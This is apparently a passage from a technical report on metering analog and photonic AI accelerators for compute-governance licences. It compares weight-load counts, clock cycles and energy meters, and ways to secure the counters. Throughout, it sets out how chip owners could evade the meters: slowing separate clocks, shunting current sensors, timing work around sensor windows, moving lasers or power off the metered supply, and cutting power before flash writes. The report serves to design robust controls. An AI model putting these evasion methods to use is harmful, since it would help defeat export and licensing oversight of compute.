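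On SRAM chips that reload weights all the time, the number of writes is little help in detecting training, but the content of the writes might be more useful. Inference loads the same blocks repeatedly, while training loads slightly different ones, so a meter could store a short digital fingerprint of each block and count only blocks with new fingerprints. This idea is untested, and the meter would also count attention matrices, which change with every input, unless the chip marked them separately.

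Any such meter covers only training done on the chip itself. Le Gallo and colleagues trained all the networks for HERMES in software on other computers and then loaded the finished weights, which is how owners would normally use an inference chip. Meters on those other computers would have to record the training.

### Drift and the need to reprogram

Phase-change weights fade after programming, which might force even an owner with a single model to come back for more loads. The conductance of a device follows

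G(t) = G(t<sub>0</sub>) (t/t<sub>0</sub>)<sup>−ν</sup>

where G(t<sub>0</sub>) is the conductance at a time t<sub>0</sub> shortly after programming and ν is the drift exponent, which sets how fast it falls. With t<sub>0</sub> at one second and an illustrative ν of 0.05, a device keeps 66% of its conductance after an hour, 57% after a day and 48% after 30 days. Each tenfold increase in time costs another 11%, so the loss slows down.

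If all devices faded at the same rate, the chip could correct the results by multiplying them by one number. HERMES can do this for each core with a digital rescaling step that writes no weights. This step doesn't correct for differences between devices. If one device has a ν of 0.04 and another 0.06, a correction based on 0.05 leaves the first 16% too high and the second 14% too low after 30 days. Only reprogramming removes that error, but it also restarts the drift at its fastest stage, which is a reason not to reprogram.

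The experiments suggest that owners could wait a long time before reloading weights. Nandakumar and colleagues' digit recogniser lost only 0.3% accuracy over more than a month without reprogramming. Falcone and colleagues' ReRAM cells also relax, through a different mechanism. The researchers measured this for a week and projected that the typical error of a multiplication would rise from 0.06 one second after programming to 0.2 after ten years, still about a third of the error in an earlier ReRAM chip. The ten-year figure is a long extrapolation from 32 cells at room temperature, and recognising digits is an easy task, so more demanding models may need reloading sooner.

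Even monthly reprogramming would be a very loose limit. In 30 days of continuous multiplication in four-phase mode, one HERMES core could perform about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> MACs on a single load. The count would rise by one per core each month whether the chip had worked or sat idle, and an owner who tolerated larger errors could skip a reprogramming. Rescaling happens more often, and a meter could record it because it is digital, but an owner could estimate and apply the correction on another computer unless the chip withheld the necessary calibration data.

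## Counting control-clock cycles

When a core keeps one model for a month, its weight-loading counter barely increases, but its clock still ticks every few nanoseconds. Digital circuits need the clock to stay synchronized, so a counter on the clock line records how long the chip has been running, whatever it was computing. On analog and photonic cores, the work done in a given running time can vary by a factor of several hundred.

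### Why Petrie chose the clock

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, gave four reasons for metering clock cycles:

1. They are the closest stand-in for the time a chip spends in use, and time is a simple thing to regulate.
2. The design only has to enable or disable chips, not control in detail how owners use them.
3. Every AI chip can keep track of its clock cycles.
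4. AI chips probably have several clocks, which a chip could compare to detect tampering.

Petrie's example licence of 10<sup>15</sup> cycles lasts 11.6 days at one billion cycles a second (1 GHz) but 29 days at 400 MHz. IBM's HERMES chip can run its multiplications at 1 GHz but its digital units only at 400 MHz, so a licence would have to specify which clock's cycles count toward the limit.

A cycle counter doesn't need to recognise the workload, so Petrie expects its firmware to be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021. The count also reveals little about the owner's business.

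A count of clock cycles is precise enough for a regulator who wants smuggled chips to stop working within a fortnight, or who wants the power to pause a whole data centre. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also allows for licences limited by time instead of operations. Petrie's 2025 design counts operations but still measures its licences in days, so that owners have time to restore a broken connection to the licensing authority.

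The cycle count stops when the chip loses power, so a cycle licence does not set a calendar deadline. An expiry date would need a real-time clock that keeps running while the chip is off. O'Gara and colleagues list real-time clocks and secure power sources among the components that licensing might need.

### Cycles without work

To measure the power HERMES uses, Le Gallo and colleagues sent it one matrix-vector multiplication command every five microseconds. Each multiplication took 133 or 520 nanoseconds, depending on the read mode, so the cores were multiplying for about 3% or 10% of the time. At 1 GHz, a meter counting clock cycles would have recorded 5,000 cycles per command, although a multiplication in the faster mode takes only 133.

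Changing weights also takes clock cycles. The photonic chip from Meyer and colleagues takes 62 milliseconds to reload its 27 weights, long enough to process 62 million input vectors. Interferometer meshes need a calculation to turn a matrix into device settings, which Zhu and colleagues put at about 1.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor for a 12 by 12 matrix. If the chip sits idle during that calculation, changing 144 weights uses about 1.5 million cycles at 1 GHz.

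Work per clock cycle also depends on the algorithm. Lightelligence's photonic accelerator runs at up to 1 GHz but takes at least three nanoseconds to return a result, according to *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (2025). If the core can accept a new input every cycle, it does three times as much work per cycle on a job with independent inputs as on one that needs each result before starting the next step.

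### Work that adds no cycles

A photonic core's control logic can run at an ordinary digital speed while the data passes through the light circuit much faster. One set of input values passing through the core is a symbol, and engineers give the symbol rate in baud, or symbols per second. The work per count is then:

**MACs per control cycle = MACs in the array × parallel channels × symbols per control cycle**

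A cycle counter records none of the three factors on the right. The array size is fixed at manufacture, but an owner may be able to change the other two.

*Fully multiplexed photonic tensor computing* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip called FieldCore that increases both. It has only 16 weights, in a 4 by 4 array. Separate data streams pass through those weights at the same time on different wavelengths and in two modes, which are patterns that light can form in the same waveguide. FieldCore also divides each stream among up to 100 radio-frequency subcarriers, but this doesn't increase the total work done because each of the resulting streams is proportionally slower.

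The researchers project 69.12 trillion operations per second, counting each MAC as two operations. Their formula gives that figure for two modes, nine wavelength groups and 120 billion symbols per second.

Suppose two owners each have a FieldCore with a 1 GHz control clock and a licence for 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. The first uses one mode and one wavelength group at 10 billion symbols a second, which gives 16 × 1 × 10 = 160 MACs per cycle, or 1.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> over the licence. The second runs the chip at its projected maximum, which gives 16 × 18 × 120 = 34,560 MACs per cycle, or 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> over the licence. Both licences run out after 11.6 days, but the second owner has done 216 times as many MACs.

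The maximum is still a projection. The researchers ran 200 streams at once, using two modes, two wavelength groups and 50 subcarriers, but tested 120 billion symbols a second on a separate circuit with two weights.

The table applies the same calculation to other designs, assuming a 1 GHz control clock for each.

| Design | MACs per control cycle |
|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues' 9 by 3 core | 27 |
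| FieldCore, one channel, 10 billion symbols a second | 160 |
| Meyer and colleagues' projected 32 by 32 core, four wavelength channels | 4,096 |
| Zhejiang University chip, 192 channels | 7,680 |
| HERMES, accurate read mode, peak | 8,066 |
| HERMES, fast read mode, peak | 31,536 |
| FieldCore, projected maximum | 34,560 |

*192-dimensional wavelength-/mode-/polarization-multiplexed photonic architecture for highly parallel optical computing* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the Zhejiang chip, which has one weight for each combination of 32 wavelengths, three modes and two polarisations (the directions in which the light wave vibrates). At 40 billion symbols a second, its 192 weights perform 7.68 trillion MACs a second.

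The paper reports 15.36 trillion operations, calculated as two polarisations × six modes × 32 wavelengths × 40 billion. But the six modes already include both polarisations, so the factor of two makes sense only if each MAC counts as two operations. The team also had too few signal generators to drive every channel at once.

Zhu and colleagues point out that adding wavelength channels raises throughput much as a faster clock does. In their simulations, energy efficiency generally improved as wavelengths were added, while the gains from a higher frequency tailed off. A news report republished by the Chinese Academy of Sciences describes a chip with more than 100 wavelengths and a theoretical peak of 2,560 trillion operations a second at a 50 GHz optical clock. At that peak, the chip would perform 2.56 million operations for each cycle of a 1 GHz control clock.

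### Getting more from each cycle

The simplest way to game a cycle meter is to keep the chip's arrays full and jobs queued so that it never waits. A regulator should assume that every owner does this. Owners who run only occasional jobs would then get much less computation than their licences nominally cover.

An owner could also choose the fastest read mode. On HERMES, this makes a bare MVM 3.9 times as fast. But one step of the image-captioning network, including the digital work, takes 1,043 nanoseconds instead of 1,430, a speedup of only 37%.

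The gain could disappear in continuous use, because each core's digital unit needs at least 640 nanoseconds per MVM, which is longer than the MVM itself takes in either mode. If every result has to pass through that unit, the chip can't average more than about 6,550 MACs per 1 GHz cycle. A regulator could use that figure as the maximum for HERMES instead of the peak of 31,536.

Photonic cores may have no such bottleneck. Meyer and colleagues' chip recognised about 98% of handwritten digits when it averaged four passes and 91% when it made one. An owner who accepted the lower accuracy could process four times as many images in the same number of cycles.

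Raising the symbol rate while the metered clock stays slow can gain more. FieldCore's results get noisier at high speed. When it detected edges in a test image, the average squared error was about five times as large at 70 billion symbols a second as at 10 billion. But the two-weight test circuit achieved more than five bits of precision at 120 billion, which is enough for many neural networks.

Physics sets some limits, though they are soft. Many photonic cores set their weights with tiny rings, each tuned to one wavelength. A ring's response repeats at regular intervals across the spectrum, so all the channels have to fit within one interval, which engineers call the free spectral range. Faster symbols spread each channel over a wider band. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues express this as:

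free spectral range ≥ N × M × f<sub>s</sub>

where N is the number of channels, f<sub>s</sub> is the sampling rate and M is a safety factor of about 10 that keeps the weighting accurate. With a typical range of one terahertz, a core could have 100 channels at one billion samples a second but only 10 at ten billion.

A regulator couldn't treat this as a hard limit. By the same rule, the Zhejiang chip's 32 wavelengths at 40 billion symbols a second would need 12.8 terahertz, but its channels span only 3.2. Yao and colleagues still found that its processed images closely matched those calculated in software. The formula indicates where accuracy starts to suffer, and an owner may accept the loss.

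Some owners could add channels after buying the chip by attaching a better light source and more modulators. In the FieldCore experiments, the lasers, modulators and receivers were separate laboratory instruments, and the weights work across a broad band of wavelengths, so the owner of a similar product could do this without altering the chip. The licence would have to assume as many channels as the light circuit can carry, not the number the seller supplied.

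### Slowing or stopping the metered clock

Most chips derive their clocks from a reference signal on the circuit board, where an owner can easily reach it. Running that reference at a tenth of its normal speed makes a cycle licence last ten times as long, but the owner gets no extra multiplications if the same clock also paces them. On HERMES, the clock sets the length of the input pulses, so an MVM takes the same number of cycles at any speed. The slowdown would help the owner only if the licence ran for a fixed time and the chip measured that time with the slowed reference.

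The attack works when the metered clock and the data clock have separate sources. An owner could then slow the metered clock to a tenth of its speed, keep the data clock at full speed and get ten times the licensed work. Photonic systems are especially vulnerable because their fast data signals may come from different equipment than their control logic.

An owner who wants a low count would gain even more by stopping the metered clock. Chips routinely switch off the clock to idle sections to save power. If the counter is in a control processor that can start a long job and then sleep, the converters may keep working while the count stops. Microsoft's optical loop has no clock, so it would keep computing even if every clock on the chip stopped.

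The count therefore depends on where the counter is placed. HERMES distributes its digital clock from the centre of the chip through a branching tree. A counter on one core's branch would miss the work of the other 63 cores, while a counter at the root would run as long as any branch needed the clock.

### Comparing clocks

Petrie's fourth reason, that a chip can compare its clocks, holds only if the clocks are independent. If the 1 GHz and 400 MHz clocks on HERMES came from the same reference, slowing that reference would slow both by the same factor. Their ratio would stay at 2.5 to 1, so comparing them would not reveal the slowdown.

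An oscillator inside the chip provides an independent check on the control clock. The simplest kind is a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates around which a signal circulates. It is small enough to place throughout a chip, and Petrie's 2025 design already puts one with fewer than 100 gates in each security block to generate random numbers. The check would count the ticks of both clocks over the same interval and reject the result if their ratio fell outside a permitted range.

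The width of that band depends on how much the oscillator drifts, since its speed changes with temperature and voltage. Suppose it can run faster or slower than normal by a fraction *d*, and the check must never reject an honest chip. An owner could cool or heat the chip and adjust its voltage until the oscillator ran as slowly as possible, then slow the metered clock as far as the check allowed. Each licence would last longer by a factor of:

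(1 + *d*) / (1 − *d*)

A plain ring oscillator can drift by 20% or more, and one that corrects for temperature and voltage by about 1%. With 20% drift the owner gains up to 50%, and with 1% drift only about 2%. These drift figures are engineering rules of thumb, not measurements from an AI accelerator, so a regulator would need test results for the specific chip across its range of temperatures and voltages. Using thousands of oscillators would average out random differences between them, but not a temperature change that affects them all.

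Petrie would cancel the rest of the licence when a check failed, which favours a wide tolerance band. Accelerators also change speed to save power, so the check would need to recognise legitimate changes. Even a loose check would limit the gain from clock tampering to about half. It would not reduce the 216-fold gap between the two FieldCore owners, because neither alters the clock.

### Counting the clock that drives the converters

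The meter could count the clock that triggers the data converters instead of the one that runs the control logic. On Meyer and colleagues' chip, the counter would advance four times for each symbol, so a higher symbol rate would use up the licence faster. An owner who slowed or stopped that clock would also slow or stop the data.

Ordinary digital logic can't count 120 billion clock cycles a second directly. Fast converters usually take their data in blocks from slower circuits, so the meter could count blocks if the hardware fixed the number of symbols in each one. Otherwise an owner could halve the count by doubling the block size.

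The converter clock runs at the same rate whether one channel is in use or 18. A regulator could count every FieldCore symbol as the full 16 × 18 = 288 MACs, but an owner who used only one channel would then get less than 6% of the licensed work. Counting each channel's converters separately would avoid that, but the meter would then be counting conversions, and at full speed FieldCore would need 8,640 input values for every cycle of a 1 GHz control clock.

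## Measuring energy draw

Every extra colour of light in a photonic core needs its own converters, amplifiers and laser power, so an energy meter would register parallel channels that a clock-cycle counter misses. An owner also can't use a chip without powering it. But a chip uses much of its power for things other than multiplying, such as keeping lasers lit, and the energy per MAC depends on how the owner runs the chip.

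Power is current times voltage, and energy is power added up over time. A meter takes readings at short intervals and adds them:

**E = sum of (V × I × Δt)**

where V is the voltage, I is the current and Δt is the time between readings. A chip that draws 12.5 amps at 12 volts uses 150 watts, or 15 joules in a tenth of a second.

The usual way to measure the current is to pass it through a shunt, a resistor with very low resistance, and read the small voltage across it. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, took apart several Nvidia graphics cards and found 0.005-ohm shunts on one of them. A current of 12.5 amps produces 0.0625 volts across such a shunt, which an ADC converts to a number.

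### MACs per joule

Engineers state a chip's efficiency in trillions of operations per second per watt (TOPS/W). A watt is a joule per second, so this equals trillions of operations per joule. Le Gallo and colleagues report 9.76 TOPS/W for IBM's HERMES chip in its fast one-phase mode and 2.48 TOPS/W in the more accurate four-phase mode. At two operations per MAC, the chip performs 4.88 trillion MACs per joule in one-phase mode and 1.24 trillion in four-phase mode.

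On HERMES, a matrix-vector multiplication on all 64 cores uses 0.86 microjoules over 133 nanoseconds in one-phase mode and 3.38 microjoules over 520 nanoseconds in four-phase mode. Both modes draw about 6.5 watts, so the difference in energy comes almost entirely from the difference in time. For multiplications alone, a regulator would therefore learn little more from an energy meter than from a clock.

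Those figures cover only the memory array, the input circuits and the ADCs. Le Gallo and colleagues also measured two pieces of real networks, including the digital processing. The table converts their results into trillions of MACs per joule, counting only the cells that hold network weights.

| Work on HERMES | One-phase | Four-phase | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare MVMs, 64 cores | 4.88 | 1.24 | 3.9 |
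| ResNet-9 layer, 8 cores | 0.47 | 0.30 | 1.6 |
| Image-captioning step, 32 cores | 0.59 | 0.39 | 1.5 |

In the two network rows, the analog multiplication uses about 14% of the energy in one-phase mode and about a third in four-phase mode. The digital circuits use most of the rest and do the same work in either mode, so the choice of mode matters less. All four network results lie within a factor of two, so they vary much less than the other proxies. But both examples fill their cores almost completely, and a layer that left most of a core empty would get far fewer MACs per joule.

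Lightmatter's processor performs 65.5 trillion operations a second on 78 watts of electrical power, or 0.84 trillion operations per joule. It also uses 1.6 watts of optical power, and a laser draws more electrical power than it emits as light. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues put laser efficiency at about 35% for lasers on their own indium phosphide chip and about 9% for lasers bonded to silicon. If the 78 watts exclude the lasers, the total is between 83 and 96 watts, and the processor performs as few as 0.68 trillion operations per joule. A licence would have to state whether its energy figure includes the lasers.

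Ansari describes proposals to estimate how much computation a data centre performs from its electricity use, and rates power monitoring as deployable today for coarse detection. An inspector would need to know which chips the site used, because their efficiency varies. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues list HERMES at 9.76 TOPS/W and Lightmatter's processor at 0.81 TOPS/W, a twelvefold difference, although the HERMES figure is for multiplications alone, at lower precision.

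### Power that flows without any work

Some of a chip's power is static, meaning that the chip draws it whether or not it is computing. Transistors leak current, and amplifiers need a steady current to be ready for a signal. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) gives the idle power of an Nvidia A100 as about 76.7 watts, so an energy meter would record about 276,000 joules for an idle hour.

Photonic cores draw more static power than electronic ones, because the lasers stay on and many designs use heaters or other powered devices to hold each weight. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues give enough figures to estimate how much of the power is static in a photonic crossbar, a design that divides each input beam among all the outputs. The estimates below are for a core with 32 inputs and 32 outputs that processes a billion input vectors a second. One version holds its weights with powered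 attenuators, at 25 milliwatts each, and the other stores them in phase-change material, which needs no power to hold them.

| Part | Powered weights | Phase-change weights |
|---|---|---|
| Holding 1,024 weights | 25.6 W | 0 |
| Lasers | 5.5 W | 17.6 W |
| 32 amplifiers | 1.0 W | 1.0 W |
| 32 DACs and 32 ADCs | 0.25 W | 0.25 W |
| **Total** | **32.3 W** | **18.8 W** |

The lasers use so much energy because only 1/1,024 of the light from any one input reaches any one output. The phase-change version needs even more light because its brightest and darkest weights are closer together, which weakens the signal.

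The converters are the only part of this core whose power clearly rises with the work, and they use about 1% of the total. A core that computed half the time would use almost as much energy as one that computed constantly, so an energy meter would measure little more than how long the core was on.

Other photonic designs divide their energy use differently. Zhu and colleagues simulated 8 by 8 cores with 12 wavelengths and a clock rate of 5 GHz, and found that converters and modulators used more energy than lasers or data movement. Small cores lose less light, so they need less laser power, while a fast clock requires more conversions per second. A regulator would have to measure each component's share of the energy for each design.

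Fixed power distorts the count when the crossbar with powered weights uses more wavelengths. With four channels, the lasers, amplifiers and converters use four times as much power, but the weights use no more, so the total rises from 32 to about 52 watts. The core does four times as many MACs on 1.6 times the power, or about 2.5 times as many per joule. A cycle counter would undercount the MACs by a factor of four.

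A licence could charge only for energy above the idle level. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* measures programs' energy use this way, subtracting idle power times running time from the total. On the crossbar, though, the remainder would be too small to measure reliably. A sensor with a 5% error could be wrong by 1.6 watts, more than six times the power the converters use.

### What a conversion costs

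Sun and colleagues model the energy of one reading by an ADC with *b* bits as:

**E = (k<sub>1</sub> b + k<sub>2</sub> 4<sup>b</sup>) V²**

V is the supply voltage and *b* is the number of bits. The constants were fitted to the most efficient published ADCs. For a chip with 28-nanometre circuits running at 0.9 volts, k<sub>1</sub> is 100 femtofarads and k<sub>2</sub> is one attofarad (1/1,000 of a femtofarad). At eight bits, the first term, k<sub>1</sub> × *b*, is 800 femtofarads and the second, k<sub>2</sub> × 4<sup>*b*</sup>, is about 66, so a reading takes 0.70 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The second term quadruples with each added bit and overtakes the first at about ten bits. At 12 bits a reading takes 14.6 picojoules. A DAC uses less energy, at 50 femtofarads × *b* × V², or 0.32 picojoules for eight bits.

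Photonic cores need much faster converters. Zhu and colleagues model their power as:

**P = FoM × 2<sup>b</sup> × f**

where f is the number of conversions per second and FoM, the figure of merit, is the energy per conversion step. A converter with *b* bits has 2<sup>b</sup> steps, so one conversion takes FoM × 2<sup>b</sup>. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues estimated the figure of merit from published converters. The last column applies it to eight bits.

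| Converter | Conversions per second | Energy per step | Energy per 8-bit conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAC | 1 billion | 15 ± 5 fJ | 3.8 pJ |
| DAC | 10 billion | 16 ± 5 fJ | 4.1 pJ |
| ADC | 1 billion | 15 ± 5 fJ | 3.8 pJ |
| ADC | 10 billion | 50 ± 15 fJ | 12.8 pJ |

The same 8-bit reading thus takes 0.7 picojoules in a good analog core and 12.8 in a fast photonic one. The full range is wider. Andrulis and colleagues found that published ADCs with the same resolution and speed can differ in energy use by orders of magnitude, because their designers had different aims.

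### How the data changes the reading

*CiMLoop* (2024) is a modelling tool for chips that compute in memory. It multiplies the average energy of each kind of action, such as setting a DAC or reading an ADC, by the number of times the action occurs, then adds up the results. The averages depend on the data, because a large number can take more energy to represent than a small one.

On HERMES, an input of zero produces no voltage pulse and a weight of zero barely conducts, so neither draws much current. Lower current in the memory cells can save at most about a fifth of the energy of a one-phase multiplication. Each row of cells can carry about 100 microamps before its ADC loses accuracy, which comes to 10.8 picojoules at 0.85 volts over the longest pulse of 127 nanoseconds. The row's share of the multiplication is about 52 picojoules. The oscillator in each ADC also runs more slowly when the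 current is small, which would add to the saving.

Zeros save less energy in a core where the ADCs use most of it. In Sun and colleagues' energy model, reading a column of 256 one-bit cells takes about 0.07 picojoules in the cells and 0.70 picojoules in an 8-bit ADC, so even if the cells used no energy, the total would fall by only 9%. The owner of a sparse model would therefore pay for nearly as many joules as the owner of a dense one and get fewer useful MACs.

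Layers that are too small for the array have the same problem. Andrulis and colleagues ran layers of different sizes on their four simulated versions of RAELLA. On a large layer, adding up more values before each reading saved energy. A small layer had too few values to add, and the versions with higher-resolution ADCs used more energy because each reading took more energy.

### Is there a physical minimum?

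Random thermal motion of electrons adds noise to every electrical signal, and overcoming that noise takes energy. If physics sets a minimum energy for each conversion, a regulator could calculate the most computation any chip could do per joule and issue licences at that rate.

Circuit theory does give a minimum. An ADC stores a sample of the signal on a capacitor of size C, and thermal motion adds noise with a power of kT/C, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. A sine wave that fills a voltage range V has a power of V²/8. To reach a signal-to-noise ratio of SNR, the capacitor must therefore be at least 8kT × SNR/V², and charging it takes CV², or 8kT × SNR. An ideal converter with *b* bits has an SNR of 1.5 × 4<sup>b</sup>, so:

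**E<sub>min</sub> = 12 kT × 4<sup>b</sup>**

At room temperature kT is about 4.1 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. The table compares this minimum with Sun and colleagues' model of the best real converters.

| Bits | Thermal minimum | Best real ADCs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.000013 pJ | 0.32 pJ | 25,000 |
| 8 | 0.0033 pJ | 0.70 pJ | 215 |
| 12 | 0.83 pJ | 14.6 pJ | 17 |

Photonic ADCs are further from the minimum. At eight bits, they use about 1,200 times the minimum energy at a billion readings a second and about 3,900 times at ten billion.

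The gap between the thermal minimum and actual energy use makes the minimum nearly useless for licensing. A HERMES reading covers 256 MACs at 12 bits, so the thermal limit allows about 307 trillion MACs per joule, but HERMES achieves at most 4.88 trillion. If a licence set its energy allowance at the thermal limit, a HERMES owner could run at most 1.6% of the computation it nominally covered. The minimum also depends on the chip's design and settings. Reading at 8 bits instead of 12 lowers it 256-fold, and a core that does thousands of multiplications before each reading, as Microsoft's optical computer can, spreads it over far more work.

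Light has a similar minimum, because the signal must stand out from the noise in the photodetector. *Green Light* (Bhatta and Thakkar, 2026) gives a formula for how many bits a detector can distinguish at a given brightness. With the paper's component values and a billion readings a second, four bits need about 16 microwatts of light, which agrees with the 22 ± 12 microwatts that Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues estimate. Eight bits need about 0.9 milliwatts. More light can't take the detector much past eight bits, because fluctuations in the laser grow with its brightness. The 32 detectors in the crossbar with powered weights need less than a milliwatt of light in total, but its lasers draw 5.5 watts, nearly 8,000 times as much.

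Designers can still reduce the energy per MAC by a lot, so a rate approved by a regulator today would soon be out of date. Bhatta and Thakkar simulated photonic accelerators that represent each 8-bit number as a stream of 256 on-or-off pulses instead of a level of brightness. This removes the DACs and lets the detectors tolerate more noise. Energy per inference fell by about 91%, so each joule would do about 11 times as much work, but the chips would be more than four times as large.

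### Getting more from each joule

Keeping the chip busy and using every wavelength both spread the static power over more work. Neither requires trickery, and efficient data centres do both anyway.

Lower precision also saves energy. On HERMES, switching to the fast mode gives 1.5 to 1.6 times as many MACs per joule in real layers. The savings could be larger on a photonic core with adjustable lasers. By Bhatta and Thakkar's formula, dropping from eight bits to four could cut the light needed at each detector by a factor of about 56.

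Running the chip at a lower voltage also lowers the energy reading. HERMES can run at 0.85 to 0.95 volts, and energy in Sun and colleagues' model rises with the square of the voltage, so the lowest setting would use 20% less energy than the highest. Transistors leak less current when they are colder, so better cooling also lowers the reading for the same work.

Moving equipment off the metered supply could hide much more energy use. Lightelligence's PACE uses a thermoelectric cooler to control its temperature, as Liu and colleagues describe. An owner could use chilled water to help keep a similar chip at the right temperature, so that the cooler used less electricity. Moving the lasers would have a larger effect. If an outside laser supplied the phase-change crossbar with light through an optical fibre, the metered power would drop from 18.8 watts to 1.2, and a licence for a fixed number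 of joules would last almost 16 times as long. The regulator would have to measure the incoming light as well, or approve only designs with built-in lasers.

### How accurate the sensors are

Today's accelerators already measure their own power. Yang and colleagues tested these measurements on more than 70 Nvidia chips of over 25 models. They could handle about 20 of the chips directly, and checked some of those against an external meter. Most readings were within 5% of the true power. Nvidia's documentation had claimed an error of no more than five watts, which is less than 1% for a chip drawing 700 watts. More recent documentation gives 5%, according to *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026).

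A 5% error would hardly matter to a licence because MACs per joule vary so much. Yang and colleagues found that each card's readings rose almost perfectly in line with its true power, so a manufacturer could measure the error at the factory and correct for it.

Timing is a bigger weakness. On the A100 and H100, the sensor averages power over only 25 of every 100 milliseconds. When Yang and colleagues ran the same short program four times on an A100, the reported power ranged from 80 to 200 watts. For a load that switched on and off every tenth of a second, the error in measured energy had a standard deviation of up to 30%. They reduced this to below 5% by adding short delays that shifted the load relative to the sensor's 25-millisecond window.

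An owner could instead use delays to hide energy use. If the owner paused the chip for the 25 milliseconds when the sensor is active, the chip would do about three quarters of its normal work while the sensor reported close to idle power. The owner can't control the sensor's cycle, which begins when the chip starts up, and would have to find the timing by trial and error.

Nvidia's data-centre chips also keep a running total of energy in thousandths of a joule. The total can only go up, which is what a licence meter needs, but sources disagree about its accuracy. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) treats it as exact because the hardware does the adding. *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* warns that gaps in the sensor's sampling carry over into the total and can shift the measured energy by 35% on average. Yang and colleagues tested the power readings, not this total. A regulator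 could determine the total's accuracy on a given chip with a laboratory power meter. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) used a meter accurate to 0.07% of the reading plus 0.04% of its range to measure a server with four H100s.

### Where the sensor sits

The shunts that Yang and colleagues found were on the circuit board, not inside the chip, and owners already know how to defeat them. Overclockers, who run chips beyond their rated speed, short them out so that a card draws more power than its limit allows. Soldering an identical resistor in parallel with a shunt halves the resistance, so the sensor reads half the current and a licence for a fixed number of joules lasts twice as long.

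Le Gallo and colleagues measured HERMES's current on the board too, ahead of the regulators that set the chip's supply voltages. An owner with such a board could connect another power supply after the sensor and power the chip without the meter recording it. A sensor on the chip would make this harder, but it would have to cover every power input. On HERMES, each core has 72 contacts for its analog and digital supplies. Graphics cards have fewer inputs, but they still draw power from both a cable and the slot they plug into. The external meter that Yang and colleagues used missed up to 10 watts from one of the slot's supply lines.

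Some of Nvidia's older and cheaper cards have no current sensor and estimate power from signals that show how active each part of the chip is. A meter on an analog chip could do something similar by multiplying the number of conversions by a stored energy figure. Soldering a resistor to the board wouldn't change its reading, but because the reading would be calculated from the conversion count, it couldn't serve as an independent check on that count.

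## Protecting the counter and tying it to the core's output

Estimating a chip's energy use from its conversion count requires an accurate count, as does charging for a licence by the conversion. An owner could interfere with the count at several points. It begins as an electrical signal beside the converters and travels along a wire to a counter. The chip must save the counter's value before the power goes off, and another circuit must compare that value with the licence and stop the core when the allowance runs out.

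Most chip security research has focused on protecting a chip's user from outsiders. O'Gara and colleagues point out that under a usage licence, the user may be the attacker, with the chip in hand and years to study it.

### Getting the signal to the counter

Users can reset the performance counters on today's accelerators, so an owner could zero the count before the allowance ran out. O'Gara and colleagues propose a secure meter whose value users can't change and that resets only on approved occasions, such as when a licence is renewed.

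A cryptographic signature on a reading proves which chip sent it, but not that the number is correct. If someone has cut the wire to the counter, the chip will still produce a valid signature on a number that is too low.

One way to protect the counter is to put it in the path of a signal the core needs, such as the "conversion finished" signal that goes to the registers storing the results. If a side branch merely carries a copy of that signal to the counter, anyone can cut the branch to stop the count and leave the core working. If the signal has to pass through the counting circuit to reach the registers, cutting it stops the results as well. Petrie's 2025 design uses the same idea, placing the transistors that check licences right beside transistors that the chip needs for ordinary work, so that editing one set risks breaking the other.

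HERMES has a convenient place for such a counter. Le Gallo and colleagues describe a 24-bit bus in each core that carries the ADCs' results to a register array, where digital processing begins. All of a program's results normally take that route, but the designers would still have to look for other ways for results to leave the core, such as a test mode that reads a converter directly. Petrie proposes that auditors check a chip's physical layout to confirm that every data path passes through several security circuits.

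An owner can also disturb a counter through its power supply, because a brief voltage dip, called a glitch, can make a digital circuit skip a step. A counter with its own supply could fail while the converters kept working, but if it shares a supply with the result registers, a dip deep enough to lose a count will probably corrupt the results too. Petrie also suggests circuits that detect glitches and erase the remaining allowance.

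### How big the counter has to be

A counter that runs out of digits goes back to zero, which would erase the record of the owner's past use. The designer can make the counter permanently stop the chip at that point instead, but then it needs enough digits to last for the chip's whole working life.

At full speed in its fast mode, HERMES reads all 16,384 of its ADCs every 133 nanoseconds, or about 1.2 × 10<sup>11</sup> conversions a second. At this maximum rate, a 64-bit counter would fill in a little under five years. If every result has to pass through the cores' slower digital units, the counter would take about 23 years to fill.

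Counting whole MVMs is much easier. All 256 ADCs in a HERMES core finish together, so one signal can mark all their conversions, but the meter then counts the whole core as used even when a model uses only part of it. The table shows how long counters of different sizes would last at full speed.

| What the counter records | Events a second | 32 bits | 48 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input values on FieldCore, projected maximum | 8.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 0.0005 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 days |
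| ADC results on HERMES | 1.2 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 0.03 seconds | 38 minutes | 4.7 years |
| MVMs on HERMES, all cores | 4.8 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 9 seconds | 6.8 days | 1,200 years |
| MVMs on one HERMES core | 7.5 × 10<sup>6</sup> | 9.5 minutes | 14 months | 78,000 years |

FieldCore, the photonic chip that sends 18 parallel channels through 16 weights, would overflow a 64-bit counter of input values in less than a month, so its meter would need a wider counter or a larger counting unit, such as a block of a thousand symbols.

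### Saving the count

If the count were lost when the power was cut, an owner could erase it by unplugging the chip. So the meter needs a monotonic counter, which can only go up and keeps its value while the chip is off. O'Gara and colleagues think flash memory is the most likely place to store it. But flash is slow to write and wears out, so the chip can't update it after every conversion. They suggest counting in ordinary fast memory and copying the value to flash periodically, perhaps once an hour. A capacitor would hold enough charge to make one last copy if the power failed.

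An owner who disabled the capacitor could cut the power just before each copy to flash and hide nearly a full interval of use every time. Shorter intervals reduce the amount of use an owner could hide but wear out the flash faster.

| Time between copies | Copies in five years | Most use that one power cut could hide |
|---|---|---|
| One second | 158 million | One second |
| One minute | 2.6 million | One minute |
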